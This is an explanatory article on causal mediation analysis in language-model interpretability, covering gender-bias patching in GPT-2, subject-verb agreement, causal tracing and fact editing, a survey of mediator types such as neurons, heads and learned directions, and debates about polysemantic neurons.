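The nurse prompt comes from the Professions dataset. It combines 17 templates, such as "The … said that" and "The … was fired because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 examples. Vig and colleagues kept only professions that GPT-2 reads as a single token. To test neurons by noising, they stored each neuron's activation at "man" and inserted it at "nurse" in the clean run.

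The prompts for studying attention heads come from Winobias and Winogender, two collections for testing whether stereotypes affect how a system interprets pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" makes "she" the nurse, and "was screaming" makes "she" the farmer. The measure is again the probability of the less stereotypical continuation divided by that of the more stereotypical one. The counterfactual prompt changes "she" to "he".

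Here, Vig and colleagues replaced only a head's attention weights from the final pronoun, not its whole output. The patch therefore changes how much the head attends to each token, and any change in its output follows from that.

The main Winobias results describe how the bias works in sentences that show it, because Vig and colleagues filtered the examples first. They removed examples with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of those with a positive effect. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 examples and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249.

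### Total effects by model size

The experiments used four sizes of GPT-2 and a compressed version called DistilGPT-2. The control was an untrained copy of GPT-2 small, with the same architecture but random weights.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
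| Small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.9 |
| Large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

The control shows that the effects come from training, not the architecture. Vig and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. Winobias and Winogender broadly support this, but on the Professions data the smallest model has a larger effect than three of the four bigger ones. Effects on the Professions data are hundreds of times larger in most models, because "man" is explicitly gendered, while a pronoun in Winobias only affects which of two people the sentence seems to be about.

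In the longer article, Vig and colleagues split the Professions result by stereotype and report a much larger effect for female professions than for male ones, 129 against 15 in GPT-2 small. They suggest that stereotypes about women's jobs are stronger. But the two labels may be swapped. The overall average of 112 requires about 85% of the examples to be in the group labelled female, and the same calculation gives 81% or 82% for the other model sizes. Yet the article lists 130 of the 169 professions as male and only 29 as female.

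### Ten heads and four hundred neurons

On Winobias, the heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small are in the middle layers. To see how few heads could match the effect of patching all 144 at once, Vig and colleagues built a set greedily, adding at each step the head that most increased the set's effect. Ten heads were enough, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5, counting from 0. The other 134 can still matter, because many heads reduce the effect and some of their contributions cancel out.

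The top three heads seem to do different things. In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, head 5.10 attends to the person the stereotype links with the pronoun, head 5.8 to the words just after that person is mentioned, and head 4.6 to the other person. The direct and indirect effects of the top heads nearly added up to the total effect, which is not guaranteed in a nonlinear network.

There are too many neurons for greedy selection, so Vig and colleagues ranked them by individual effect and added them in groups of 96. Patching about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching them all. With 768 neurons in the embedding and in each of the 12 layers, that is about 400 out of 10,000. According to the longer article, 57% of the selected neurons were in the embedding and the first hidden layer, which together hold 15% of all the neurons.

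Patching every neuron at "nurse" amounts to swapping the word, so it reproduces the total effect of 112. The neurons' individual effects add up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but much of the gap could come from measuring a ratio, because independent contributions to a logit difference multiply on this scale. If 100 neurons each raised y by 4% independently, their separate effects would add up to 4, while together they would multiply y by about 50.

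Three measures other than the ratio gave broadly similar patterns, though with the effects less concentrated in a few components. The findings varied more across models. Two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a few dominant heads. In BERT, which fills in missing words, whether a few heads dominated depended on how Vig and colleagues scored continuations of several tokens. None of the other models had GPT-2's steep drop in neuron effects after the embedding.

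### Why heads and neurons pointed to different layers

The neuron experiment located gender bias at the start of the network, while the head experiment located it in the middle. The type of mediator may not explain this difference, because the two experiments also differed in almost every other way.

| | Neurons | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Professions | Winobias and Winogender |
| Word changed | "nurse" to "man" | "she" to "he" |
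| Output compared | two pronouns | two continuations |
| Patched value | activation at the profession | attention weights from the last word |
| Strongest effects in GPT-2 small | embedding and first hidden layer | layers 4 and 5 |

The position of the patch explains part of the neuron result. At the embedding, the prompts differ only at the word "nurse" or "man", so the whole effect has to pass through the neurons there. By the last layer, the activation at "nurse" can affect only the prediction of the next word, so it can't change what follows "that". The joint effect of a layer's neurons must therefore equal the total effect at the embedding and zero at the last layer, whatever the network has learned. The informative results are how quickly the effect falls between those layers and how few neurons account for it.

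Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, tested heads on a version of the Professions data. They patched the heads' outputs at the last word of the prompt, and the top ten heads in GPT-2 small were mostly in the final layers, a different location from the heads in the Winobias experiment. They suggest that the dataset explains the difference. But Vig and colleagues had replaced attention weights rather than outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

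Their second experiment supports the idea that the two datasets involve different components. They fine-tuned only those ten heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, a broader test of stereotypes, the model had rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 58% of cases, and this fell to 56%. Fine-tuning ten random heads left it at 58%. On a different part of Winobias, fine-tuning the chosen heads worked no better than fine-tuning the random ones.

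Heads and neurons may also work in sequence. The word "nurse" would activate gender-related neurons early on, and attention would later carry that information to the end of the prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) describes this order in newer models. The 2020 experiments are compatible with this account but cannot confirm it, because none of them tested both heads and neurons on the same prompts.

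### Two genders and one language

The ratio y compares only two answers, and Vig and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't determine how much probability an unbiased model should give to "they". They repeated the neuron experiment with "person" in place of the profession, measuring "they" against "he". The total effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four models from DistilGPT-2 to large, and in GPT-2 medium the neuron effects were spread over all layers. Vig and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

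That reading is uncertain because "they" can be plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" probably refers to other people, and the experiment cannot distinguish this use from a singular "they" referring to the accountant. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) treats neutral as a third category with its own set of sentences.

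The difficulty also applies to concepts other than gender. In the paper's published NeurIPS 2020 reviews, one reviewer asked what the intervention would be for a neuron that might encode one of twenty topics. A researcher can compare topics in pairs, but each pair tests only one contrast, and a neuron that separates sport from politics may not separate sport from music.

All the prompts were in English, where few nouns mark gender. In a language where the word for "nurse" has masculine and feminine forms, the prompt would often determine the pronoun, and y would measure grammar as well as stereotype.

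### Subject–verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the same design to grammatical number, which suits a two-way contrast better than gender does. They swapped singular and plural subjects in six sentence structures and compared the probabilities of the two verb forms. Swapping the subject also swaps which verb is correct, so the total effect is the ratio of the correct verb's probability to the wrong verb's with one subject, multiplied by the same ratio with the other subject, minus 1. If the correct verb is 50 times as likely as the wrong one in both cases, the total effect is 50 × 50 − 1 = 2,499. The measured effects for adjacent subjects and verbs were between 1,000 and 5,000 and did not grow consistently with model size.

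In GPT-2, the neuron effects rose towards the last layers when the verb came straight after the subject. When other words came between, as in "The mother behind the cars approves", the effects peaked at the embedding and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms for agreement. If they patched at the subject, as Vig and colleagues patched at the profession, then the subject's position is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. When the subject is the last word of the prompt, the model predicts the verb from that position, so neurons there can affect the prediction even in late layers. If more words follow, the information has to leave that position before the last layer.

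Finlayson and colleagues' evidence on which neurons were involved depends less on this argument. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, structures that linguists would consider similar shared more of their top 5% of neurons. They found no consistent pattern for attention heads. This is not surprising if they patched attention weights, because a head may attend to singular and plural subjects alike. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) later extended the question to other languages.

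### What debiasing changes

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) used mediation analysis to compare GPT-2 small before and after attempts to reduce its bias. One method continued training on text with the gendered words swapped, and another increased dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They also fine-tuned models to detect toxic comments. Neuron effects were concentrated in the embedding and first hidden layer, and the largest changes after fine-tuning were there too. The attention heads with the largest effects were in different layers in different versions of the model.

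The attention-head result is hard to interpret, because the top heads of their unmodified GPT-2 were in layer 0, while Vig and colleagues had found them in layers 4 and 5 of the same model, also using Winobias. The average total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with exchanged words and to 1.86 with dropout, but after fine-tuning on one set of toxic comments it was only 0.12. Jeoung and Diesner take this as a reduction in bias, but Vig and colleagues also measured 0.12 on their Professions data for a network with random weights. A model that still used the word "woman" to choose the pronoun after "The woman said that" would have a much larger total effect even without any stereotypes, so the fine-tuning had probably damaged the model's ability to choose pronouns.

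## How the type of mediator limits what can be found

Vig and colleagues patched attention heads and neurons, which are built into GPT-2's architecture. If the model had stored gender as a weighted mixture of many neurons, their experiments could have found neurons in the mixture but not the mixture itself. In a survey released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Mueller and colleagues argue that every study has a limit of this kind, because the type of mediator largely determines which concepts a study can find and which search methods it can use. Earlier surveys grouped studies by method, but theirs groups them by mediator because two methods that test the same kind of part share its strengths and weaknesses.

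### The main types

The numbers in the table are for GPT-2 small.

| Type | How many | Native or learned | Can a researcher test every one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, and the blocks within them | 12 layers, 24 blocks | native | yes |
| Attention heads | 144 | native | yes |
| Neurons | 768 in each layer's output, 3,072 inside each MLP block | native | yes, but slowly in large models |
| Sets of neurons | about 10²³¹ for one layer's output | native | only in principle |
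| Directions and subspaces | infinitely many | usually learned | no |
| Non-linear structures | infinitely many | usually learned | no |

The network already computes everything in the first four rows, so a researcher can test these parts by patching alone. Whole layers are the easiest to test but often the least informative, since patching a layer's output at every token amounts to swapping the prompt. Sets of neurons are harder to test because there are far too many to try them all. Researchers instead build a set step by step, as Vig and colleagues did with heads, or train a mask that selects some of the neurons.

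The weights that define a direction can take any value, so nobody can list all the directions. A probe or a method that learns a subspace looks for one concept that the researcher has named. A sparse autoencoder produces a finite list of directions without anyone naming the concepts, and the researcher can then test each one. There may also be concepts that no single direction carries. An example would be a quantity that a network stored in the length of a vector, regardless of where the vector pointed.

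### Basis alignment

A concept is basis-aligned if it lies along individual neurons. Concepts A and B are not basis-aligned in a layer of two neurons that stores A along (0.6, 0.8) and B along (−0.8, 0.6). The value of A is 0.6 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.8 times the second's. The value of B is −0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second.

Suppose A is 5 higher on the clean prompt than on the counterfactual prompt, while B is the same on both. The neurons then differ by 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Patching the clean activation of neuron 1 into the counterfactual run raises that neuron by 3, which changes A by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and B by −0.8 × 3 = −2.4. To patch the direction instead, a researcher measures how much A differs between the runs and moves the activation by that amount along (0.6, 0.8). The last two columns of the table show the same patches for a pair of prompts that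 also differ by 2 in B, so the neurons differ by (1.4, 5.2).

| What the researcher patches | Change in A, prompts differ in A only | Change in B, prompts differ in A only | Change in A, prompts differ in both | Change in B, prompts differ in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.8 | −2.4 | 0.84 | −1.12 |
| Neuron 2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 4.16 | 3.12 |
| Both neurons | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| The direction for A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

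Neither neuron isolates A. Patching both neurons works when the prompts differ only in A, but if the prompts also differ in B, it transfers B as well. Only patching the direction moves A by 5 without changing B in both cases.

Single-neuron patches can mislead even when the prompts are perfectly matched. Suppose the output is A + B, the prompts differ only in A, and the total effect is 5. Patching neuron 1 changes A by 1.8 and B by −2.4, so the output changes by −0.6. Patching neuron 2 changes A by 3.2 and B by 2.4, so the output changes by 5.6. Neuron 1 seems to oppose the behaviour, and neuron 2 seems to account for more than all of it. Both impressions arise because the patches change B, which is the same in both prompts.

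The weights 0.6 and 0.8 do not appear among the network's activations, so the researcher has to supply them. Mueller and colleagues write a direction as

$$d = \alpha h_1 + \beta h_2 + \dots + b$$

where h₁ and h₂ are activations, the weights α and β stay the same for every input, and b is an optional constant. In the two-neuron layer, one perfectly matched pair would reveal the weights, since (3, 4) divided by 5 is (0.6, 0.8). Real pairs usually differ in other ways too, so researchers estimate the weights from many examples. The result then depends partly on the training data and on chance, which is not true of a neuron.

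Moving along A's direction doesn't change B because the two directions are at right angles. Two neurons allow only two such directions, so changing A or B would also change any third concept in the layer. Networks may store many more concepts than they have neurons, an idea called superposition. If they do, moving along even the correct direction can change other concepts.

Whether a concept is basis-aligned also depends on which neurons we use as the basis. The nonlinear function inside an MLP block acts on each hidden neuron separately, but not on the neurons of the block's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this is why they needed about 100 times fewer hidden neurons than output neurons to account for subject–verb agreement. Each hidden neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream,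 as Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). If that vector were (0.6, 0.8), patching this one hidden neuron would change A but not B, without any learned weights.

### Criteria that conflict

Mueller and colleagues look for mediators that explain as much as possible with as few parts as possible. They use four criteria for every study and a fifth for studies that aim to explain a behaviour to people:

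- Sparsity: the mediator uses as little of the network as possible.
- Generality: it accounts for the behaviour on the widest range of inputs.
- Selectivity: it carries the concept in question and as little else as possible.
- Faithfulness: it stays true to what the original network does. Researchers usually measure this by how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate everything else.
- Human understandability: a person can tell what the mediator represents.

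It is easy to meet some of these criteria by giving up others. The whole network, treated as a single mediator, is perfectly faithful and covers every input, but it explains nothing. Large parts tend to do well on generality and badly on sparsity and selectivity. A set of neurons is less sparse than a single neuron but can cover more cases. Learned directions can be sparse and selective, but training may find directions that the network does not use. Autoencoders also reproduce activations imperfectly, so part of the network's behaviour may depend on what their features leave out.

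Whether larger models are sparser depends on whether one counts the share of neurons they use or the number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A person trying to follow the computation has to deal with the number of neurons, even when the share is small.

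Researchers often measure faithfulness and increasingly sparsity, but they seldom measure generality, which requires carefully chosen inputs unlike those used to find the mediator. Selectivity gets little attention because many assume that a faithful and sparse mediator will also be selective. Mueller and colleagues say this assumption still needs testing. It fails in the two-neuron layer, where patching both neurons appears to work perfectly until the prompts also differ in B.

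*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a test that penalises poor selectivity. The model answers questions about a city's country, continent or language, and a patch should change the answer only if the question concerns the patched attribute. For continents in Llama 3.1 8B, patching learned subspaces gave the predicted answer 75% of the time, averaged over layers. Patching whole vectors, which carry all three attributes, did so 53% of the time.

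### One task, three purposes

The best compromise between the criteria depends on the study's purpose. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that answers multiple-choice questions.

A company might want to predict when a model will fail, so that it can decide whether to deploy the model and which answers to double-check. The company has no theory of how the model chooses an answer, so it needs an explanation, and all five criteria matter. Mueller and colleagues recommend starting with learned directions such as autoencoder features, because searching over them can reveal mechanisms that nobody anticipated. Someone still has to interpret the features, which is laborious, and written descriptions of them are often inaccurate.

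If the company only wants to correct particular wrong answers, it needs to locate their source but may not need to understand it. Mueller and colleagues suggest testing whole layers or blocks one by one, then changing the weights with an editing method such as ROME or MEMIT, which alter individual facts stored in the model. The main test is whether the answers improve. Sparsity and generality still matter, because retraining every weight could also correct the answers but cause damage elsewhere. Faithfulness needs no separate check, since a successful edit has already changed the model's behaviour.

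A researcher might instead ask whether the model represents truthfulness as an independent concept. This hypothesis already specifies what the mediator should mean, so understandability matters less. The survey recommends writing pairs of prompts that differ only in truthfulness and using them to learn a subspace. The researcher then tests whether patching the subspace changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, which Mueller and colleagues call counterfactual faithfulness. Without such pairs, the researcher can train a probe on labelled examples, but a probe gives only correlational evidence.

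They would use neurons or attention heads mainly for small artificial tasks, where single neurons may have clear meanings, or when a good autoencoder is impossible to train. They would choose neither in the three cases above.

### How far the evidence supports the recommendations

Mueller and colleagues present this matching as a hypothesis based on recent evidence. The best-supported part is the use of learned subspaces to test a hypothesis. The benchmark examined this use on multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", where the hypothesis was that a model first works out the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter.

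The benchmark separates position from letter by using pairs of prompts that differ in both. Suppose the original prompt labels its options A to D, and the counterfactual labels them Q to T and puts the correct one first. A patch that carries only the position should make the model answer "A", the first letter in the original prompt, while a patch that carries the letter should make it answer "Q". The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

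| Mediator | Position | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace | 77% (91%) | 94% (100%) |
| Set of neurons | 66% (73%) | 86% (100%) |
| Set of autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 80% (99%) |
| Whole vector | 46% (68%) | 77% (100%) |

The choice of mediator hardly mattered for the letter, since every type could carry it in at least one layer. The choice mattered much more for position, though not in every model. In the much smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B, even the whole vector reached 99% on position in the best layer. The comparison also favours learned subspaces, because the benchmark trained their directions to produce the predicted answers, whereas for neurons and autoencoder features it could only train a selection from a fixed list.

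A negative result is harder to interpret. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. No type of mediator beat chance in Gemma 2 2B, and the learned subspace reached only 65% in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it non-linearly, in which case none of these mediators could isolate it.

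The evidence for using autoencoder features to explain behaviour has weakened. The survey relies on a finding by Marks and colleagues that circuits of these features reach higher faithfulness with fewer parts than circuits of neurons. But that comparison used the output neurons of MLP blocks. Using hidden neurons and a better scoring method, Arora and colleagues found circuits about as sparse and faithful as those made of autoencoder features. The multiple-choice results do not settle the matter, because they concern concepts researchers had already named, and autoencoders are attractive mainly because they can find concepts researchers have not named.

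Researchers also disagree about how understandable neurons are. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that short descriptions can predict when hidden neurons in recent language models will be active. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but treats the figure as a rough guide because it depends on what counts as one job. The survey's low rating may therefore be out of date for hidden neurons in language models.

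The advice on locating and editing depends most on judgement. Testing whole layers takes little compute, and researchers have edited facts successfully after locating them this way. However, Mueller and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues' finding that the places patching identifies are not always the best places to edit. Researchers also have not settled how to rank the smaller parts. Marks and colleagues reduced bias more effectively by removing autoencoder features than by removing neurons. Wu and colleagues found that simpler directions learned from labelled examples steer a model better than autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap have since reported that hidden neurons, chosen without extra training, steer open models about as well as trained methods.

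## Layers, attention heads and neurons

Among the parts that need no training to patch, a whole layer is the easiest to test and also the easiest to misread.

### The layer as a bottleneck

Later layers receive everything they know about the prompt through the residual stream. Let rᵢ be the stream at position i after some layer, in a prompt of n tokens. The rest of the network is a fixed function F of these vectors, so the output on the clean prompt is

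$$Y(\text{clean}) = F\big(r_1(\text{clean}), \dots, r_n(\text{clean})\big)$$

If we replace all n vectors in the counterfactual run with their clean values, F has the same inputs as in the clean run and must give the same output. The indirect effect then equals the total effect at every layer, whatever the network has learned. Overwriting both M and B in the toy network is equivalent, and always moves the output from 0 to 7. Such a patch is useful only for checking that the code works.

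The residual stream carries earlier information past each block within a layer, so no single block is a bottleneck. Patching one MLP block at every token can therefore succeed or fail.

Patching the stream at one position is also informative, because attention has to carry information from there to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. For example, suppose we replace the activation at "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is" with the one "France" would have produced. As with the patches at "nurse" in GPT-2, patching the earliest layers should change the answer, and patching the last layers should have no effect. In those last layers, a patch at "is" should have the whole effect instead. The layers where the effect moves from "Germany" to "is" indicate where attention carries the information about the country to the last token.

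In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of swap in 12 language models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Replacing one activation produced the new answer, such as "Paris" instead of "Berlin", with a median success rate of 55%. One position often carries enough information to determine the answer, but in many cases it does not.

### Causal tracing of factual recall

The best-known use of single-position patching is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. The method has three runs:

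1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store the activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and record the new, lower probability.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the clean activation at one position in one layer.

The indirect effect is the probability in the third run minus the probability in the second. This is denoising, so it measures the pure indirect effect.

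Across about a thousand facts the model knew, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points, a little under half. Restoring it at the last token of the prompt in late layers also had large effects, unsurprisingly, since the model makes its prediction there.

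Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP blocks had an average effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention blocks. When they held the MLP blocks at their noisy values, restoring the stream in earlier layers lost most of its effect. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve the fact once the model has processed the whole subject. For the block results, they restored about ten adjacent layers at a time, so the evidence does not identify a single layer.

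### Tracing a fact and editing it

If middle MLP blocks store facts, changing their weights should change the model's answers about those facts. Meng and colleagues built the editing method ROME on this idea, and its edits worked. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited facts at different layers of the 28-layer model GPT-J and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. The correlation was close to zero. They could often overwrite a fact by editing a layer far from the one identified by tracing.

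They then made the editing problem more like tracing. In one version, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer even when noise obscured the subject. Here the tracing effect did help predict success, but it explained only about 3% of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained.

The toy network shows how both results can be right. Its output is Y = 2M + B, and M transmits six sevenths of the effect of x. We can raise the output for x = 1 from 7 to 10 by changing B from x to 4x and leaving M alone. Mediation analysis finds the route that the network uses now, but an edit can work anywhere that a change can affect the output.

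In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed that patching a single direction can change a network's answer by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. ROME's edits are closely related to such patches, so an edit may succeed in a layer that doesn't help store the fact.

Another reply is that causal tracing selects components by the wrong criterion. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues selected the MLP blocks that first add the fact to the residual stream, instead of ranking components by their effect on the output. Edits to these blocks held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. Localisation can therefore help editing, at least when it separates the components that look up the fact from those that later pass the answer on.

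A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited component normally carries the concept. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that edits optimised at random attention heads worked about as well as edits optimised at heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. ROME's success therefore does not confirm what the trace suggests about how a model recalls a fact. Anyone who wants to edit a model should compare edits at several layers. Hase and colleagues' result does not invalidate the trace itself, because restoring those activations does bring back part of the answer.

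### Recalling facts from speech

In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, which extends the text model Llama 2 to speech by turning audio into discrete tokens. They converted the facts used by Meng and colleagues to audio with a speech synthesiser and kept those that SpiritLM could complete. To add noise to the subject of a spoken prompt, they first had to find where it occurs in the audio.

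With written prompts, SpiritLM's traces were almost the same as Llama 2's. The effects appeared around the subject, especially in the middle MLP blocks, and at the last token in the upper layers. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, though some remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism only partly carries over to speech.

The method could partly explain the weaker effects. A spoken name spans many audio tokens, so restoring one of them may give back less of the subject than restoring one text token. The indirect effect here is also a plain difference in probability. If noise lowers the probability of the answer less for speech than for text, there is less to restore. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect would correct for this. The synthetic speech was also imperfect. An automatic transcriber got 19% of the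 words in the prompts wrong, although proper nouns are hard to transcribe even from good audio. Modica and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the experimental conditions or the mapping between speech and text tokens explains the difference.

### What a head adds to the stream

Attention heads are smaller parts, and they are the only ones that move information between positions. For position i, a head computes

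$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W x_j$$

Here xⱼ is the stream at position j, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and W is a matrix that the head applies to every token. The attention weights determine which positions the information comes from, and Wxⱼ is the content the head takes from position j.

An attention head's output depends on its attention weights and on the content it reads from each token. Patching the output changes both at once, which can hide how the head works. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the noun in both "The key" and "The keys", and the content there is +2 for a singular noun and −2 for a plural one. If other tokens contribute nothing, the output is 1.8 for the singular prompt and −1.8 for the plural one. Patching the whole output has an effect, but patching only the weights, as Vig and colleagues did for gender bias,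 has none. In a head that chooses between John and Mary, the content at each name could stay the same while the weight of 0.9 moves from one name to the other, so patching only the weights would have an effect.

Attention heads are good candidates to test for concepts that relate tokens to one another, such as which noun a verb agrees with or which person a pronoun refers to. An MLP block processes one position at a time, so it can compare two words only after attention has brought information about both to the same position. A model does not need a head to represent a property of a single word, such as whether "nurse" is an occupation, although a head may copy that information to other positions.

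One attention head often has several functions. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, far fewer than the number of relations in language. Each head can write to the residual stream in 64 independent directions, so its output can carry many kinds of content. Its attention weights also depend on the text, so it might follow repeated names in one passage and match brackets in another. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles.

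An indirect effect describes what a head does on the prompts tested. Ablating a head that carries grammatical number in sentences about keys may also disrupt a task that those sentences don't involve. A small effect doesn't rule out that a head carries the concept, since other heads may take over when it fails.

### Blocks and neurons in a study of harmful content

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used mediators of several sizes in one study. They tested Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, some of them trained to follow instructions. Each harmful prompt had a harmless partner, such as instructions for making a bomb and for making a cake. They inserted activations from the harmless run into the harmful run and measured

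$$\text{indirect effect} = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert$$

Each P is the probability distribution over the next token, and the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is at most 2. If the distributions from the two original runs are 1.20 apart and the patch reduces that distance to 1.05, the indirect effect is 0.15.

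| Mediator | Reported indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Whole layer, every token | near 0 in middle layers, positive in late layers, negative in the last |
| One MLP block, late layers | 0.25 in Qwen 2.5 3B, 0.15 in Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.01 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.05 in its instruction-tuned version |
| One attention block | near 0 in most layers, strongly negative in the first |
| Small group of adjacent neurons | around 0.0001 |

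Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful output arises in late MLP blocks and that a sparse set of neurons in the last layer acts as a gate. The first row of the table casts doubt on this. If the patch had replaced the stream at every token, the patched output would be identical to the harmless one, and the indirect effect would equal the whole original distance in every layer and could never be negative. The row does not show this, so the patch must have left something unreplaced, perhaps because some paired prompts differed in length or because the code replaced only part of the stream. Until the cause is known, the results for the blocks are uncertain too.

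Another problem is that the output measure counts any movement towards the harmless prompt's distribution, so a patch that changes the topic from bombs to cakes scores well even if it has nothing to do with harm. In the one pair examined closely, the most likely next token was "calor" before the patch and "shelter" after a patch to layer 22. Neither is an obvious start to a refusal or a set of instructions.

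The claim about sparse neurons also does not follow from the effects. No group of neurons stood out, as one would expect if many neurons contributed to the effect. The study patched only whole attention blocks, so opposite effects from different heads could have cancelled out.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are the smallest native parts, and for years many researchers considered them poor units of analysis, mainly because a single neuron tends to respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This is called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) repeats the standard example of a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Patching this neuron between a picture with a cat and one without may change the output, but it does not show that the neuron stands for cats.

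Superposition is one possible cause. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles, but it can hold more concepts if their directions may overlap slightly. Suppose two neurons store three concepts along these directions:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching entry of the concept's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C. Setting negative readings to zero leaves only A, at full strength. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 each for A and B and −1 for C. The network then detects A and B at only half their strength. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

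It also makes neurons hard to patch. Raising the first neuron by 1 raises the reading for A by 1 and lowers those for B and C by 0.5 each, so a change in the output may come from any of the three.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is a hypothesis about why it happens. In the previous section's two-neuron layer, both neurons responded to both concepts, even though there were no more concepts than neurons.

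In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the hidden neurons of MLP blocks, because the stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, the case against patching neurons in the stream does not apply to hidden neurons.

### The return to neurons in 2026

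In 2023, hidden neurons seemed very hard to interpret. Anthropic had people rate the neurons of a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata attributes the earlier confusion to faults in the architecture and weak tools, not to superposition.

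Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures reflect how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

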